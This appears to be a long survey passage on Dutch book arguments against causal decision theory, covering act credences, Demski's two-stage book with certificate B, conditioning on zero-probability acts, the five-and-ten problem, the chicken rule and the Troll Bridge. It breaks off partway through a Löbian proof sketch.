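Joyce defends act credences because an agent sometimes needs to predict her own acts. In Egan's case, as in Death in Damascus, her leaning towards an act is evidence about what the act would cause, and she would be ignoring that evidence if she refused to predict what she will do. Once her deliberation has settled, however, Joyce treats her act credences as measures of how strongly she is motivated towards each act, rather than as straightforward predictions. She may think that people with her motives shoot 40 per cent of the time without having credence 0.4 that she will shoot. If Joyce is right about this, a bookie cannot assume that her settled credence is her betting price.

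Arif Ahmed answers a related argument that an agent's choice is no evidence of what a predictor did. On this argument, while an agent deliberates, the question of what she will do is the same as the question of what she should do. For example, a gambling addict's past lapses give him no reason to gamble, so they shouldn't affect his view of what he will do. Ahmed replies that "I will do it" can express either a prediction or an intention, and that the lapses are relevant to the addict's prediction but not to his intention. Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, is not sure about this reply but agrees that the argument fails. In Newcomb's problem, the hypothesis that the predictor foresaw one-boxing makes one-boxing likely, though it gives the agent no reason to one-box.

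Schwarz also distinguishes an agent's credence at the start of deliberation from her credence at the end. Evidence about her past may shape her initial credence. If she is rational and knows it, her final credence will follow her judgement of which act is right. An agent who follows CDT in Newcomb's problem might begin with an act credence of 0.4 for one box. As she sees that taking both is better, that credence should fall close to 0, and her credence that the opaque box is full should fall from 0.402 to about 0.01. If she could foresee this on Monday, her act credence would be close to 0 then too, and the ticket without a refund would be almost worthless. The example works only if the agent is still unsure on Monday what she will do.

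In *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction*, Yang Liu and Huw Price argue that Levi's thesis holds if credences are defined as dispositions to bet, as in Ramsey's work, but that a slight extension of this definition makes it fail. They think much of the dispute between Joyce and Levi is about words. Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), rejects the thesis and proposes several uses for credences about one's options. On the account in *Prediction and Decision* (2026), an agent can go directly from her reasons for an act to a view of the future in which she performs it, without first collecting evidence that she is reliable. The pricing formula works as long as she can also, on Monday, regard Tuesday's act as something that may or may not happen.

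### When the bet is a reason to act

Suppose an agent has credence 0.1 that she will swim in a cold lake tomorrow, and she would pay $20 to avoid the swim. Multiplying her credence by the payoff gives a value of $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if she swims. But if she owned the ticket, she would swim and come out $80 ahead, before subtracting the ticket's price, so she should be willing to pay far more than $10 for it.

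Buying a bet can also change the likely value of X. In a discussion of the online post *Dutch-Booking CDT*, one commenter imagines an agent, perhaps a robot, that can take a left path with utility 0 or a right path with utility −10. It will go left unless something goes wrong, and the most likely fault is a hit by a cosmic ray, which lowers its utility by 1,000. So if it goes right, a ray has almost certainly hit it. Now suppose it pays 1 for a ticket that pays 12 if it goes right and no ray has hit it. By its earlier credences, the ticket is nearly worthless. But once it holds the ticket, going right brings 12 − 10 = 2, so it goes right on purpose, and going right is no longer a sign of a cosmic ray. The purchase has changed both P(a) and E(X | a).

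The post's reply uses a different ticket, which pays 2 if the robot goes right and a ray has hit it. Suppose the chance of a hit is one in a million, and a hit would make the robot go right. The ticket is then worth about two millionths, so the robot should buy it for one millionth whether it follows CDT or EDT. Owning the ticket gives the robot no worthwhile reason to go right, so the formula holds.

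In Egan's case, a change in the act credence may also change the conditional expectation. Suppose the agent comes to think she is more likely to shoot, but holds fixed how often people with and without the lesion shoot. When her act credence rises from 0.28 to 0.40, her credence in the lesion must rise from 0.30 to 0.50, and her credence in the lesion given that she shoots rises from 0.75 to 0.35 / 0.40 = 0.875. She could instead hold the 0.75 fixed and revise her view of how the lesion affects people like her. Joyce leans towards the first way of updating but has no decisive argument for it. An agent who updates this way cannot assume that a ticket that tempts her to shoot affects only P(a).

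The refund in a conditional bet helps preserve independence. Once the agent has paid for an ordinary ticket, she can collect only by performing a, so the ticket adds E(X | a) to the conditional expectation of a and nothing to that of any other act. A conditional bet at the fair price adds nothing to the conditional expectation of any act, because its expected gain is zero if she performs a and she gets her money back if she doesn't. The bet therefore gives an agent who follows EDT no new reason to perform a or to avoid it, but it can give one to an agent who follows CDT. If she has paid $0.99 for the conditional bet in Newcomb's problem, it lowers the causal expectation of taking one box by $0.99 − $0.402 = $0.588. This doesn't affect her choice, since she already prefers both boxes by $1,000, but in Death in Damascus a similar sum could decide between two nearly tied cities. Bookies in these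 arguments usually keep their bets small for this reason, although that may not help when two acts are exactly tied.

Bets on the weather need a similar idealization. As Rabinowicz notes, an offer to bet on an event naturally makes people suspect that the seller knows something they don't, and this can lower their credence in the event. Philosophers avoid this problem by imagining that the offers come from a random mechanism. But a bet on one's own act may change the buyer's motives even if she has no suspicions about the seller.

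### Christiano's argument

In *EDT vs CDT*, the computer scientist Paul Christiano (2018) argues briefly that the agent should use the early bettor's expectations at the moment of choice too. Suppose her options are L and R. If she picks L, she should then expect whatever is likely given that she picks L, and likewise for R. She is therefore choosing between these two prospects, and should take the one with the higher expected utility. Whichever she picks, she will not expect the outcomes to have the probabilities P(outcome | do L) or P(outcome | do R) where these differ from the conditional ones, so she should not use them to decide.

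If an agent in Newcomb's problem has credence 0.4 that she will take one box, her causal expected value is 402,000 for taking one box and 403,000 for taking both. But once she has chosen, she will expect 990,000 if she chose one box and 11,000 if she chose both.

A causal decision theorist can accept all this and reply that the causal figures only compare the two acts with the contents of the box held fixed, and were never forecasts. On this view, the agent's choice shows how good her prospects are but does not put the million in the box. Christiano's argument assumes that she should choose the act that will leave her with the better expectation, which causal decision theorists dispute. The argument is more convincing about Monday's bet, where she only wants to know what to expect if she takes one box. A causal decision theorist can therefore use 0.99 for betting and 0.402 for choosing without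 contradiction, unless a bookie can make her trade at both figures.

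## The two-stage Dutch book against causal expectations

Abram Demski, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found two ways to make a causal decision theorist trade at both figures. In his 2019 version, the agent bets as part of her act and reverses the bet afterwards. In his 2020 version, she bets beforehand and reverses the bet as part of her act.

### A bet made with the act

Demski set out the 2019 version in *Dutch-Booking CDT*, using Death in Damascus with a predictor who is never wrong and travel that doesn't reduce utility. The agent is equally likely to stay or flee, so by her causal expectations she has a 0.5 chance of surviving in either city. The bookie lets her add a side bet to whichever city she chooses. The bet costs 1 unit of utility and pays 3 if she survives. She chooses the bet and the city together, so she evaluates both by CDT and expects the bet to gain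 her 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5.

Once she has acted, she knows which city she is in, and so she knows that Death is there too. The bookie now offers her 0.5 in return for a promise to pay him 3 if she survives. She is certain that she won't, so she accepts.

| | She survives | She dies |
|---|---|---|
| Side bet, bought for 1 | +2 | −1 |
| Later promise, sold for 0.5 | −2.5 | +0.5 |
| Both together | −0.5 | −0.5 |

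If the predictor is right, the later deal reduces her loss. The side bet alone costs her 1, and the bookie gives half of it back. In exchange, he profits even if the predictor is wrong, so the two trades together are a Dutch book. Oesterheld and Conitzer's published argument is similar. It starts with a single choice that loses money in expectation and extends it to a sure loss.

Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, also argues that CDT can lead to a guaranteed loss over a sequence of choices. While choosing, an agent who follows CDT ignores what her act reveals about things it does not influence, but she takes this evidence into account in her next decision. Ahmed attributes the problem to the idea that agents have a special perspective on the acts they are contemplating, which lets them disregard connections that any observer would see.

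Causal decision theorists have their own reason to worry about such a loss. The simplest argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem rests on the principle that an agent shouldn't choose an act if she knows that a specific alternative would leave her better off. According to *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a commentary on Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed holds that whatever supports this principle also supports a similar principle for sequences of choices. The agent in Damascus violates the principle for sequences, because she would have been 0.5 better off, wherever Death was, if she had gone to the same city and refused both bets.

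A reader of Demski's post suggested that the agent might avoid the Dutch book by never deciding, since whenever she is about to go to one city she has reason to prefer the other. But on Joyce's account her credences settle at 0.5, where the side bet looks good to her.

### A certificate for any gap

In *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?*, also from 2019, Demski asked for a general theorem on when the trick works, and for the assumptions behind it. A reader who wanted something more realistic than a mind-reading Death proposed a game for a large group of causal agents. Each answers "Sensible", which earns $1, or "Exceptional", which earns nothing. Those in the majority then lose $2, and those in the minority gain $2. If the agents all reason alike and give the same answer, they all lose money. But this is not a Dutch book, because anyone in the minority makes money. When most answer "Sensible",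 the house loses money overall if more than a third answer "Exceptional".

Demski had already tried reversing the order of the trades in his reply about the robot and the cosmic ray. The robot first pays one millionth for a ticket that pays 2 if it goes right and a ray has hit it. While it is choosing a path, the bookie offers it a tenth of a millionth for a promise to pay him 2 under the same conditions. If the robot accepts, the ticket and the promise cancel, and it has lost nine tenths of a millionth. But if it were going right, it might refuse. Going right does not cause rays, so by its causal expectations the promise would then cost two millionths, far more than the bookie offers.

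The 2020 version avoids this difficulty by writing the causal expectation into the bet. Take any act a for which the agent has positive act credence and whose two expectations differ. Write c for its causal expectation, E(U | do a), and e for its conditional expectation, E(U | a), where U is her utility from the original problem, leaving the bets aside. If she performs a, certificate B pays its holder

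- c − U, if c is greater than e;
- U − c, if c is less than e.

If she does anything else, B pays nothing. If the payoff is negative, the holder owes the bookie that amount. Whether e is above or below c, the holder is betting that U will fall on the same side of c as e.

Before she chooses, the agent prices B like any other early bet on her own act. It is worth her act credence for a times its expected payoff given a, which comes to

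P(a) × |c − e|.

This is positive, so the bookie can choose an amount d small enough that 2d is less than the value of B. He sells her B for 2d.

As she chooses, the bookie offers to buy B back for d. She can accept or refuse along with any of her original acts, which doubles the number of her options. If she performs an act other than a, B pays nothing. If she performs a, the causal expectation of B's payoff is c − c = 0. Selling B therefore raises the causal expectation of every act by d, so under CDT she should sell whatever else she does. She has then paid 2d, received d and returned B to the bookie, so she has lost d however things turn out.

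In Damascus, let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let a be staying. The agent's act credence is 0.5, her causal expectation of staying is 0.5, and her conditional expectation is 0. B therefore pays 0.5 − U if she stays, so she receives 0.5 if she dies and owes 0.5 if she lives. In advance, B is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to her. With d = 0.05, the bookie sells it to her for 0.10 and buys it back for 0.05.

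| | Stays and dies | Stays and lives | Flees |
|---|---|---|---|
| B bought for 0.10 | +0.40 | −0.60 | −0.10 |
| B sold for 0.05 | −0.45 | +0.55 | +0.05 |
| Both together | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

In Newcomb's problem the gap is reversed. If the agent's credence that she will take one box is 0.4, that act has a causal expectation of 402,000 and a conditional expectation of 990,000. B pays U − 402,000 if she takes one box, so she then receives $598,000 if the opaque box is full and owes $402,000 if it is empty. Before she chooses, B is worth 0.4 × (990,000 − 402,000) = $235,200 to her. If she buys it for $2,000, she will think it a bargain, but she will sell it back for $1,000 as she reaches for the boxes.

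The bookie could charge more than 2d at the start and pay less than d at the end. The most he can be sure of making is just under P(a) × |c − e|, or 0.25 in the Damascus case. The sure loss in Lewis's Dutch book is also the probability of the evidence times the gap between two credences.

An agent who follows EDT would also pay 0.10 for B, but the bookie could not be sure of buying it back. She evaluates staying by her conditional expectations, which make B worth 0.5, so she would not sell it for 0.05 and stay. She might even stay because of the bet, since she expects to die in either city and B would pay her 0.5.

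Demski gives a more general reason why EDT avoids such reversals. The possible courses of events form a tree that branches at each choice and observation. If payoffs depend only on what the agent actually does, an act changes nothing outside its own branch. Her early estimate of what a later choice contributes is then the conditional expectation she will use when she chooses, multiplied by the probability of reaching that choice. Multiplying by a positive probability does not change the ranking of her options, so she never wants her later self to choose differently. This argument covers the ordinary Newcomb problem, but not problems in which a predictor rewards her for what she would have done in another situation.

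### Seeing the resale coming

The foresight objection to Lewis's book applies here too. A sophisticated chooser will not buy B, because she foresees losing 0.05 if she buys it and nothing if she doesn't. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, compared the later bet to a tax. Someone with credence 0.5 in rain can reasonably refuse an even bet on it if she will owe tax on her winnings but cannot deduct her losses. Similarly, an agent who refuses to pay 0.10 for B may still think B itself is worth 0.25.

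Keeping the second offer secret doesn't help the bookie. If the agent is unsure whether he will return, buying B gains her an expected 0.15 if he stays away and costs her 0.05 if he comes back. She should buy if she thinks the chance of his return is below 0.75. But she is then taking a reasonable risk of a small loss for a larger expected gain. Maher compares this to walking past his neighbour's house, which gives the neighbour an opportunity to shoot him but isn't irrational.

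One might reply that a rational agent does not expect to make choices she now disapproves of, so she can't be relying on such an expectation when she refuses B. Maher considers a similar reply on behalf of Reflection and rejects it as circular, because it assumes that rational people agree with their later selves, which is what the Dutch book was supposed to prove.

The better response is to bring back the persistent bookie from Skyrms's *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?* (1993). The following application to certificate B is original, not a result from Skyrms or Demski.

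Suppose that, as the agent chooses her act, the bookie offers to pay her d to take the opposite side of B, so that she owes him whatever B would have paid. If she already holds B, the two bets cancel and she has in effect sold B back. Otherwise, she is left with an open bet against B. At the moment of choice, B has a causal expectation of zero for every act, so she will accept the offer either way.

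She can foresee all this in advance, when B still seems to her to be worth P(a) × |c − e|. If she refuses B, she will later accept d for taking on a debt with that expected cost, so her prospects are d − P(a) × |c − e|. If she buys B, she loses d. Buying is better whenever

−d > d − P(a) × |c − e|, that is, whenever 2d < P(a) × |c − e|,

and this is the condition the bookie already met when he set his price. In Damascus she expects to lose 0.20 if she refuses B and 0.05 if she buys it. The sophisticated chooser therefore buys it, knowing that she will lose 0.05. This reasoning requires that holding B, or owing on it, does not change which act she performs.

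Skyrms also asked whether the bookie's threat to return is credible, since an agent could ignore a threat that the bookie would lose money by carrying out. But here, a bookie who shares the agent's early credences and does not know which city she will choose expects to gain 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20 by returning after a refusal.

The 2019 version is also persistent, because Demski stipulates that the later deal is available whether or not the agent took the side bet. By the agent's causal expectations, the later deal alone is worth 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, while the two deals together are worth −0.5. She expects to accept the later deal in any case, so she adds the side bet, although she would do better still if she could stop herself from reversing it. But here the bookie's threat to offer the later deal is not credible. If he reasons as she does after the act, he knows that she will die, and he would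 be paying 0.5 for a worthless promise. She gains little if he therefore doesn't offer the later deal, because she then values the side bet at 0.5 and takes it, and if the predictor is right she loses the whole 1.

Foresight therefore does not protect her, but whether her loss makes her irrational is a separate question. Levi's answer to the persistent bookie also applies here. When she decides about B, she cannot yet make her later choice, so she never picks an option while a better one is available. Skyrms agreed with Maher that rationality does not always require avoiding Dutch books. Demski himself wondered in 2019 how special a status such arguments should have.

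### Why she sells

In the 2019 version, the agent learns between the trades which city she has gone to. Critics said that she also learns something between the trades in the 2020 version. They argued that when she considers an act, she supposes that she will perform it, and she may reasonably give up a bet in light of that information.

Demski replies that considering an act is not the same as learning that one will perform it, and that even learning this would not excuse the loss. An agent can reasonably buy a ticket and sell it for less after bad news, provided that other news would have led her to keep it. But if she can tell beforehand that she will sell it for less no matter what she learns, she should not have bought it.

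A more direct reply is that learning cannot explain why she sells B in both cases. If she learned that she was going to stay, she would become certain of dying, and B would be worth 0.5 to her. She would sell it for 0.05 only if she learned that she was going to flee, which would make B worth 0 to her. The average of these values, 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25, is the value she gave B at the start, as it should be for someone who expects to learn.

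What matters is that the bookie attaches the sale to the act, as the following comparison shows.

| When he offers 0.05 for B | What B is worth to her | Does she sell? |
|---|---|---|
| Before she chooses a city, as a separate decision | 0.25 | No |
| As part of choosing a city | 0, whichever city she chooses | Yes |
| After she has stayed | 0.5 | No |
| After she has fled | 0 | Yes |

If she decides about the sale before she acts, she treats her act as an uncertain event and takes into account what it would reveal about Death. If she decides afterwards, she knows what she did and also takes into account what it reveals. She ignores this connection between her act and Death only when she chooses the sale and the act together.

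This comparison also answers an objection that CDT is a rule for choosing, not for believing. As in the reply to Christiano, CDT uses the causal figure of 0.5 to rank her options, not as a forecast, so the book shows no conflict in her beliefs. But the argument doesn't require such a conflict. A rule for choosing must rank staying and selling B against staying and keeping B. CDT ranks selling higher by 0.05, although she is certain that B will pay 0.5 if she stays. Anyone who raises this objection therefore accepts each step of the argument and disputes only whether to call the result inconsistent.

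Some philosophers compare the agent to an imp that sits on her shoulder and bets on what she does, but has no influence over her. The usual Dutch book arguments apply to the imp's credences about her acts, so they argue that her own credences should not be exempt. A critic pointed out that the imp never has to act and so never reaches the point where it would sell B. Demski agreed, and claimed only that the imp would make its predictions from conditional probabilities, as EDT does. The comparison therefore supports the price she puts on B in advance, but it cannot show that she should use the same price when she chooses.

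The numbers written into B must still match her expectations when she chooses. Suppose her credence that she will stay rises from 0.5 to 0.9 between the two trades. Her causal expectation of staying falls to 0.1, but B still pays 0.5 − U. If she stays, B is now worth 0.4 by her causal expectations, and she would not sell it for 0.05. B could be rewritten to refer to her later expectations, but that again raises the question of what she should pay for it in advance. The sure loss therefore requires an agent whose credences have stopped changing before she buys but who is still unsure what she will do, such as Joyce's deliberator in Damascus, settled at 0.5.

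### What the bookie has to know

The usual restriction on the bookie's knowledge applies here too, and he might seem to break it if he can predict an act the agent is unsure of.

The bookie does not have to predict what the agent will do. He must know her two expectations of a to write the certificate, and her act credence to set his price. These are facts about her own state of mind, and she knows them too. Whatever she does, he sells her B for 2d and then offers d to buy it back. She gives up the bet in either case, because it looked worthless on the causal reckoning if she performs a and has lapsed if she does not. He collects d without needing to know where Death is or what is in the opaque box.

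The bookie must also know that the agent follows CDT, just as Lewis's bookie must know how the agent plans to change her credences. An agent who sometimes used causal expectations and sometimes conditional ones might still lose money, but the bookie could not be sure of it beforehand.

### What Demski concludes

In 2020 Demski explicitly declined to treat the argument as a defence of EDT, though it can easily be read as one. He claimed that the causal and conditional expectations of an act should agree whenever the agent gives positive credence to performing it. An agent can achieve this by giving up causal expectations. She can also keep them and revise her view of what would happen if she performed each act, until her causal expectations match the conditional ones. Demski preferred the second option because he thought that a rule with its own counterfactuals gives better advice in some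 other problems.

He also uses "CDT" more broadly than most philosophers do, to cover any rule that evaluates acts by what would happen if the agent performed them, whether or not that depends on physical causes. Some of these rules recommend taking one box, because they treat the agent's choice and an accurate prediction of it as results of the same reasoning. Such a rule is also open to the book if it leaves a gap between the expectations of any act the agent might perform.

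Demski's conclusion is stronger than what the proof shows. The proof shows that if there is a gap, and the agent's act credence is positive and stays fixed, then there are two trades that CDT recommends and that together lose money. To conclude that the expectations ought to agree, one must add that a rational agent's rule of choice would not recommend such a pair. Rabinowicz advised that an agent who will decide about offers separately should have attitudes that make this safe, but he did not think she should seek safety no matter what she had to give up. A causal decision theorist may well think she would have to give up too much here. To close the gap in Newcomb's problem, she would have to value taking one box at 990,000 and taking both at 11,000, as if her choice could affect what is already in the opaque box.

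She would then take one box, so in this case accepting Demski's conclusion would lead her to the same choice as EDT. But his argument works against her only while she thinks she might take one box. If she is certain that she will take both, her credence that the opaque box is full is 0.01, and her causal and evidential expectations of taking both boxes are each 11,000. The two expectations then differ only for taking one box, and a certificate that pays only if she takes one box is worth nothing to her.

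## Acts the agent is certain not to perform

Suppose an agent who follows CDT is certain that she will take both boxes. To find her credence that the opaque box is full, given that she takes one box, she must divide P(full and one box) by P(one box). Both are 0, so the ratio is undefined, and her other credences are compatible with any value for this one. Her expected payoff conditional on taking one box is therefore undefined too.

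The two-stage book fails against an agent who is certain not to take one box, for two reasons. To write a certificate on taking one box, the bookie must know whether the act's conditional expectation e is above or below its causal expectation c, but e is undefined. Even if someone supplied a value for e, he couldn't sell her the certificate, because it would be worth nothing to her.

### How the loss shrinks

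When her act credence is positive, the bookie's sure profit on one certificate can come as close as he likes to P(a) × |c − e|. In Newcomb's problem with a 99 per cent accurate predictor, the figures for taking one box are:

| Act credence | Causal expectation c | Conditional expectation e | Gap | Limit of the sure loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 990,000 | 490,000 | 245,000 |
| 0.01 | 19,800 | 990,000 | 970,200 | 9,702 |
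| 0 | 10,000 | undefined | undefined | 0 |

From the first row to the second, the gap nearly doubles, but the possible loss falls by 96 per cent. A bookie might make up for a low act credence by selling more certificates, but selling more doesn't help him when each one is worth nothing.

On the traditional view, any sure loss, however small, is a sign of irrationality. Demski also considers a more lenient standard from work on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims not yet proved or refuted. A reasoner with limited computing power will lose some money to bookies, so the standard requires only that bookies whose computing power is also limited cannot take unlimited amounts from it. Under this standard, an agent might reasonably tolerate a large gap for an improbable act and take longer to close it.

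A causal agent who is certain of what she will do avoids the Dutch book in Newcomb's problem. She can't rely on such certainty in Death in Damascus, where neither act is ratifiable, so an agent who knows that she follows CDT can't be certain of either. Demski points out that a causal decision theorist who answers the Dutch-book argument by saying that agents know what they will do must give up the usual causal treatment of such cases.

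### Can Dutch books supply the missing value?

Scientists often condition on events of probability zero. A navigator may work out her position from her exact distance to a landmark, although each exact distance had probability zero beforehand. Andrei Kolmogorov's 1933 theory of conditional probability covers such cases. It treats the distance as one of a family of possible findings and requires a plan that sets the navigator's credence in each hypothesis H after each finding. For any group of findings, the integral of the planned credences in H, weighted by the probabilities of the findings, must equal her present credence that H is true and the finding is in that group.

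Rescorla proves that a bookie can inflict a sure loss on anyone whose plan breaks this rule. If her plan obeys it, any set of acceptable bets that gives her a positive probability of loss also gives her a positive probability of gain. But the rule doesn't fully determine the plan, because changing it for a group of findings with total probability zero alters none of the averages. Rescorla accepts that Dutch books can't settle the plan any further. His later paper *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization* (2023) extends the theorems to agents who may become certain of falsehoods, and again finds that infinitely many plans can satisfy the rule.

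An agent who is certain that she will take both boxes gives probability zero to finding that she took one. The theorems permit her to plan to have credence 0.99 that the opaque box is full if she finds this, or credence 0.01. They would constrain her plans more if she had a continuous range of acts. For example, someone about to walk an unknown distance along a road might give each exact distance credence zero but give credence 0.3 to walking between one and two miles. The rule would then constrain her expectations at almost every distance in that range, but not on a stretch of road that she was certain not to reach.

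Rescorla also cites a 1994 result by Vann McGee, who proved a Dutch book theorem and its converse for finite lists of findings, some of which may have probability zero. McGee used Karl Popper's theory, in which conditional probabilities are basic and need not be defined as ratios of unconditional probabilities. On this approach, the agent can have a credence of 0.99 that the box is full given that she takes one box. But this value comes from the problem's description of the predictor, not from her unconditional credences. Rescorla notes that Popper's theory ties conditional probabilities only loosely to unconditional ones.

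### A paid cancellation

Demski asks what the bookie could do if the agent did have the missing conditional expectation. Suppose she is certain to take both boxes but accepts 990,000 as her expectation conditional on taking one. She won't pay for a bet that is void unless she takes one box, so the bookie pays her $1 to accept it. If she does take one box, she will receive $980,000 if it is full and owe $20,000 if it is empty. She accepts because she is certain that the bet will be void.

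As she chooses, the bookie offers to cancel the bet for $5,000 if she takes one box. Her credence that the box is full is 0.01, so if she takes one box, the bet has a causal expectation of 0.01 × 980,000 − 0.99 × 20,000 = −$10,000. CDT therefore ranks taking one box and paying $5,000 to cancel the bet above taking one box and keeping the bet. If she did pay, she would lose $4,999 on the two trades whatever the box contained, and would give up a bet with a conditional expectation of $970,000.

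The agent takes both boxes and keeps the dollar, so this is not a Dutch book. Demski shows that CDT ranks an act combined with a sure loss above the same act alone. He thinks this still counts against CDT, though less than a real Dutch book would.

A causal decision theorist can reply that the agent is comparing two acts she is certain not to perform. Rescorla discusses a similar case, in which an agent gives credence zero to something possible and so accepts a bet that can lose but never win. Abner Shimony used such bets to argue that no possibility should get credence zero. Rescorla agrees with Alan Hájek that a merely possible loss need not trouble someone who is certain it won't happen. The agent in Demski's example also has no reason to regret the cancellation unless she accepts the figure of 990,000, which her unconditional credences don't support.

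### Evidential choice needs the value too

A causal agent who is certain to take both boxes can still work out the causal expectation of taking one, because she uses her unconditional credence that the opaque box is full. Pruss (2026) points out in *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events* that an evidential agent can't do the same, because she needs an expectation conditional on the act. Suppose a perfectly rational agent follows EDT and prefers A to B because E(U | A) is greater than E(U | B). She then has no chance of doing B, so P(B) is 0, E(U | B) is undefined, and she can no longer make the comparison that was her reason for choosing A.

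Pruss is not fully satisfied with the answer that real people are never perfectly rational and always have some chance of choosing badly. Someone choosing between a donut and a year of torture may have no chance of choosing the torture, however imperfect she is in general, and it would be odd if she therefore had no rational basis for choosing the donut.

His other reason concerns a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good. Under certain independence conditions, a perfectly rational choice made with more information has at least as high an expected value as one made with less. Suppose an agent can have $40 for certain or a gamble that pays $100 if a coin lands heads and nothing otherwise. Without further information, she should gamble, and she expects $50. If she will see how the coin landed before choosing, she can take the gamble if it landed heads and the $40 if it landed tails, so she expects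 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = $70. But someone who would panic on seeing the coin and always take the worse option would expect only 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 0 = $20.

The usual reading of the theorem is therefore about perfectly rational agents, and an appeal to human imperfection can't rescue that reading. A perfectly rational agent who has seen heads is certain to gamble, so if she follows EDT, her expectation conditional on taking the $40 is undefined. Pruss notes that the theorem is still mathematically correct. He thinks one could probably apply it to a series of agents who come ever closer to perfection, though he would prefer not to need this.

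The five-and-ten problem shows that an undefined expectation can also lead to a bad choice. An agent that knows its own program must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Suppose it is certain that it will take the $5. Its expectation conditional on taking the $10 is then undefined, but its program requires a number and may use an arbitrary one, such as 0. The agent then takes the $5, which makes its prediction correct, so it has no false belief about its own conduct that experience could expose.

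*EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, by Jessica Taylor, describes this outcome as extremely unstable. If the agent gave taking the $10 a credence of even one in a million, the expected payoff conditional on taking it would be (0.000001 × 10) / 0.000001 = 10, and the agent would take the $10. Taylor uses this to construct a version of EDT that uses limits to fill in missing values. CDT always gives the $10 a definite value, but Taylor sees a problem with it too. If a deterministic agent always takes the $10, then supposing that it takes the $5 means supposing that a physical law fails, which might have other consequences.

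### Reasons for giving every act some credence

If the agent gives every act positive credence, the conditional expectations used in both EDT and the two-stage book are defined. The agent can ensure this by exploring at random, performing each act with some small probability. Learning programs do this to collect data on what their acts lead to. Demski once relied on this defence but now likes it less.

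He also considers the chicken rule, by which an agent refuses to perform any act it can prove it will perform. If its logic is sound, such an agent can never prove what it will do, since it would then do something else. The agent must also assign credence zero only to refuted possibilities. A stronger version of the rule makes the agent perform any act whose credence falls below a small threshold.

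Demski's third defence, which needs no special rule, is that an agent can follow a deterministic procedure without knowing its result before it finishes, just as someone can know the rules of multiplication without knowing a particular product. One could try to use a Dutch book to show that she ought to know all the consequences of her own design, but Demski thinks this is too much to expect of any agent with limited computing power.

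Even when an agent's positive credence in an act makes the conditional expectation defined, that expectation can be a poor guide to choice. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes a case like that of the robot and the cosmic ray, except that the agent will take its best option only if a ray hits it. Given that it takes this option, it has been hit and would pay a large sum to have itself reset, so EDT might rank a worse option higher. The conditional expectation reflects the accident that could lead the agent to take the best option, but the agent needs to know what would happen if it took that option on purpose.

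Alex Mennen, commenting on Demski's 2020 argument, raised a similar objection to random exploration. Suppose the agent intends to take both boxes but has a 0.01 chance of slipping and taking one, and the predictor foresees slips as accurately as choices. By the figures in the second row of the table, a certificate on taking one box is worth $9,702 to her, and the bookie sells it to her for $2,000. As she chooses, he offers to buy it back for $1,000. She ties the sale to her intended act of taking both boxes. If she succeeds, she loses $1,000 overall. If she slips, she still holds the certificate, with an expected payoff of $970,200. Her expected gain from the trades is 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (970,200 − 2,000) = $8,692, so she has no sure loss. Another reader compared the certificate to insurance against a seizure that might make her press the wrong button. If she avoids pressing it, she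 loses little by giving up the insurance.

Mennen also considers an agent who can decide in advance whether to sell if she slips. He argues that she would keep the certificate, because the causal expectation of taking one box applies if she intends to take one box, not if she intends to take both and slips. If her uncertainty comes instead from information she will receive before acting, the bookie could write the certificate in terms of her later expectations. But it would then be worthless to her, since it would have value only if she knowingly chose an act that looked worse at the time.

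Demski replies that CDT is a theory of what agents ought to do and gives advice even to agents who don't always follow it, including those who explore at random. So even if Mennen's agent escapes the loss, CDT still recommends the losing trade. Demski adds that defenders of CDT can hardly object to judging the theory by such advice, since they often use cases that no consistent follower of CDT or EDT would face.

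The reply is less convincing if a slip does not count as something the agent can choose. CDT advises agents about what they can choose, and Mennen's agent chooses only what to attempt. She may still be certain that she won't attempt to take one box, and then the relevant credence, her credence that she will make the attempt, is again zero. Uncertainty about her own computation avoids this difficulty because it concerns the choice itself. It is easy to see how such uncertainty could last in Death in Damascus, but harder in Newcomb's problem, where a causal agent needs only to notice that the two boxes together contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone.

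Demski also suggests that an agent has a reason to try an act when her causal expectation of it is far below her conditional expectation. If she faces the problem repeatedly, a few trials might show that the higher figure is right. He conjectures that an agent who plans far enough ahead, and doesn't fear an irreversible mistake, will keep trying such acts until the two expectations agree. A causal decision theorist could answer that trials of Newcomb's problem would teach her nothing. She already expects to find the million almost every time she takes one box, and denies only that taking one box puts it there.

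### The Troll Bridge

Rules that keep every act possible can also cause an evidential agent to choose badly. *Troll Bridge* presents a problem, based on results by Sam Eisenstat, in which an agent decides whether to cross a bridge guarded by a troll. The agent gets 10 for crossing safely and 0 for not crossing. If it crosses for a bad reason, the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a similar problem without the troll. One act is worth 5, and the other is worth 10 if the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent and 0 if they are not.

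In the version aimed at EDT, the agent gives credence zero to anything its logic refutes. It follows the chicken rule, so it performs any act that it gives credence zero to performing. Otherwise it chooses the act with the higher conditional expectation, and stays if the two are tied. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because its credence in crossing was zero. If the agent's logic is consistent, this won't happen and the bridge is safe, but the agent cannot prove that its logic is consistent.

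Let S be the claim that if the agent crosses, it gets −10. The agent can now reason as follows.

1. Suppose that my logic proves S, and that I cross.
2. My credences respect proofs, so if crossing has a conditional expectation at all, it is −10. Staying is worth 0, so I can't have crossed because crossing looked better.
3. I must therefore have crossed because my credence in crossing was zero. The troll blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
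4. So if my logic proves S, then S is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, a logic that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. The reasoning so far takes place within my logic, so my logic proves S.

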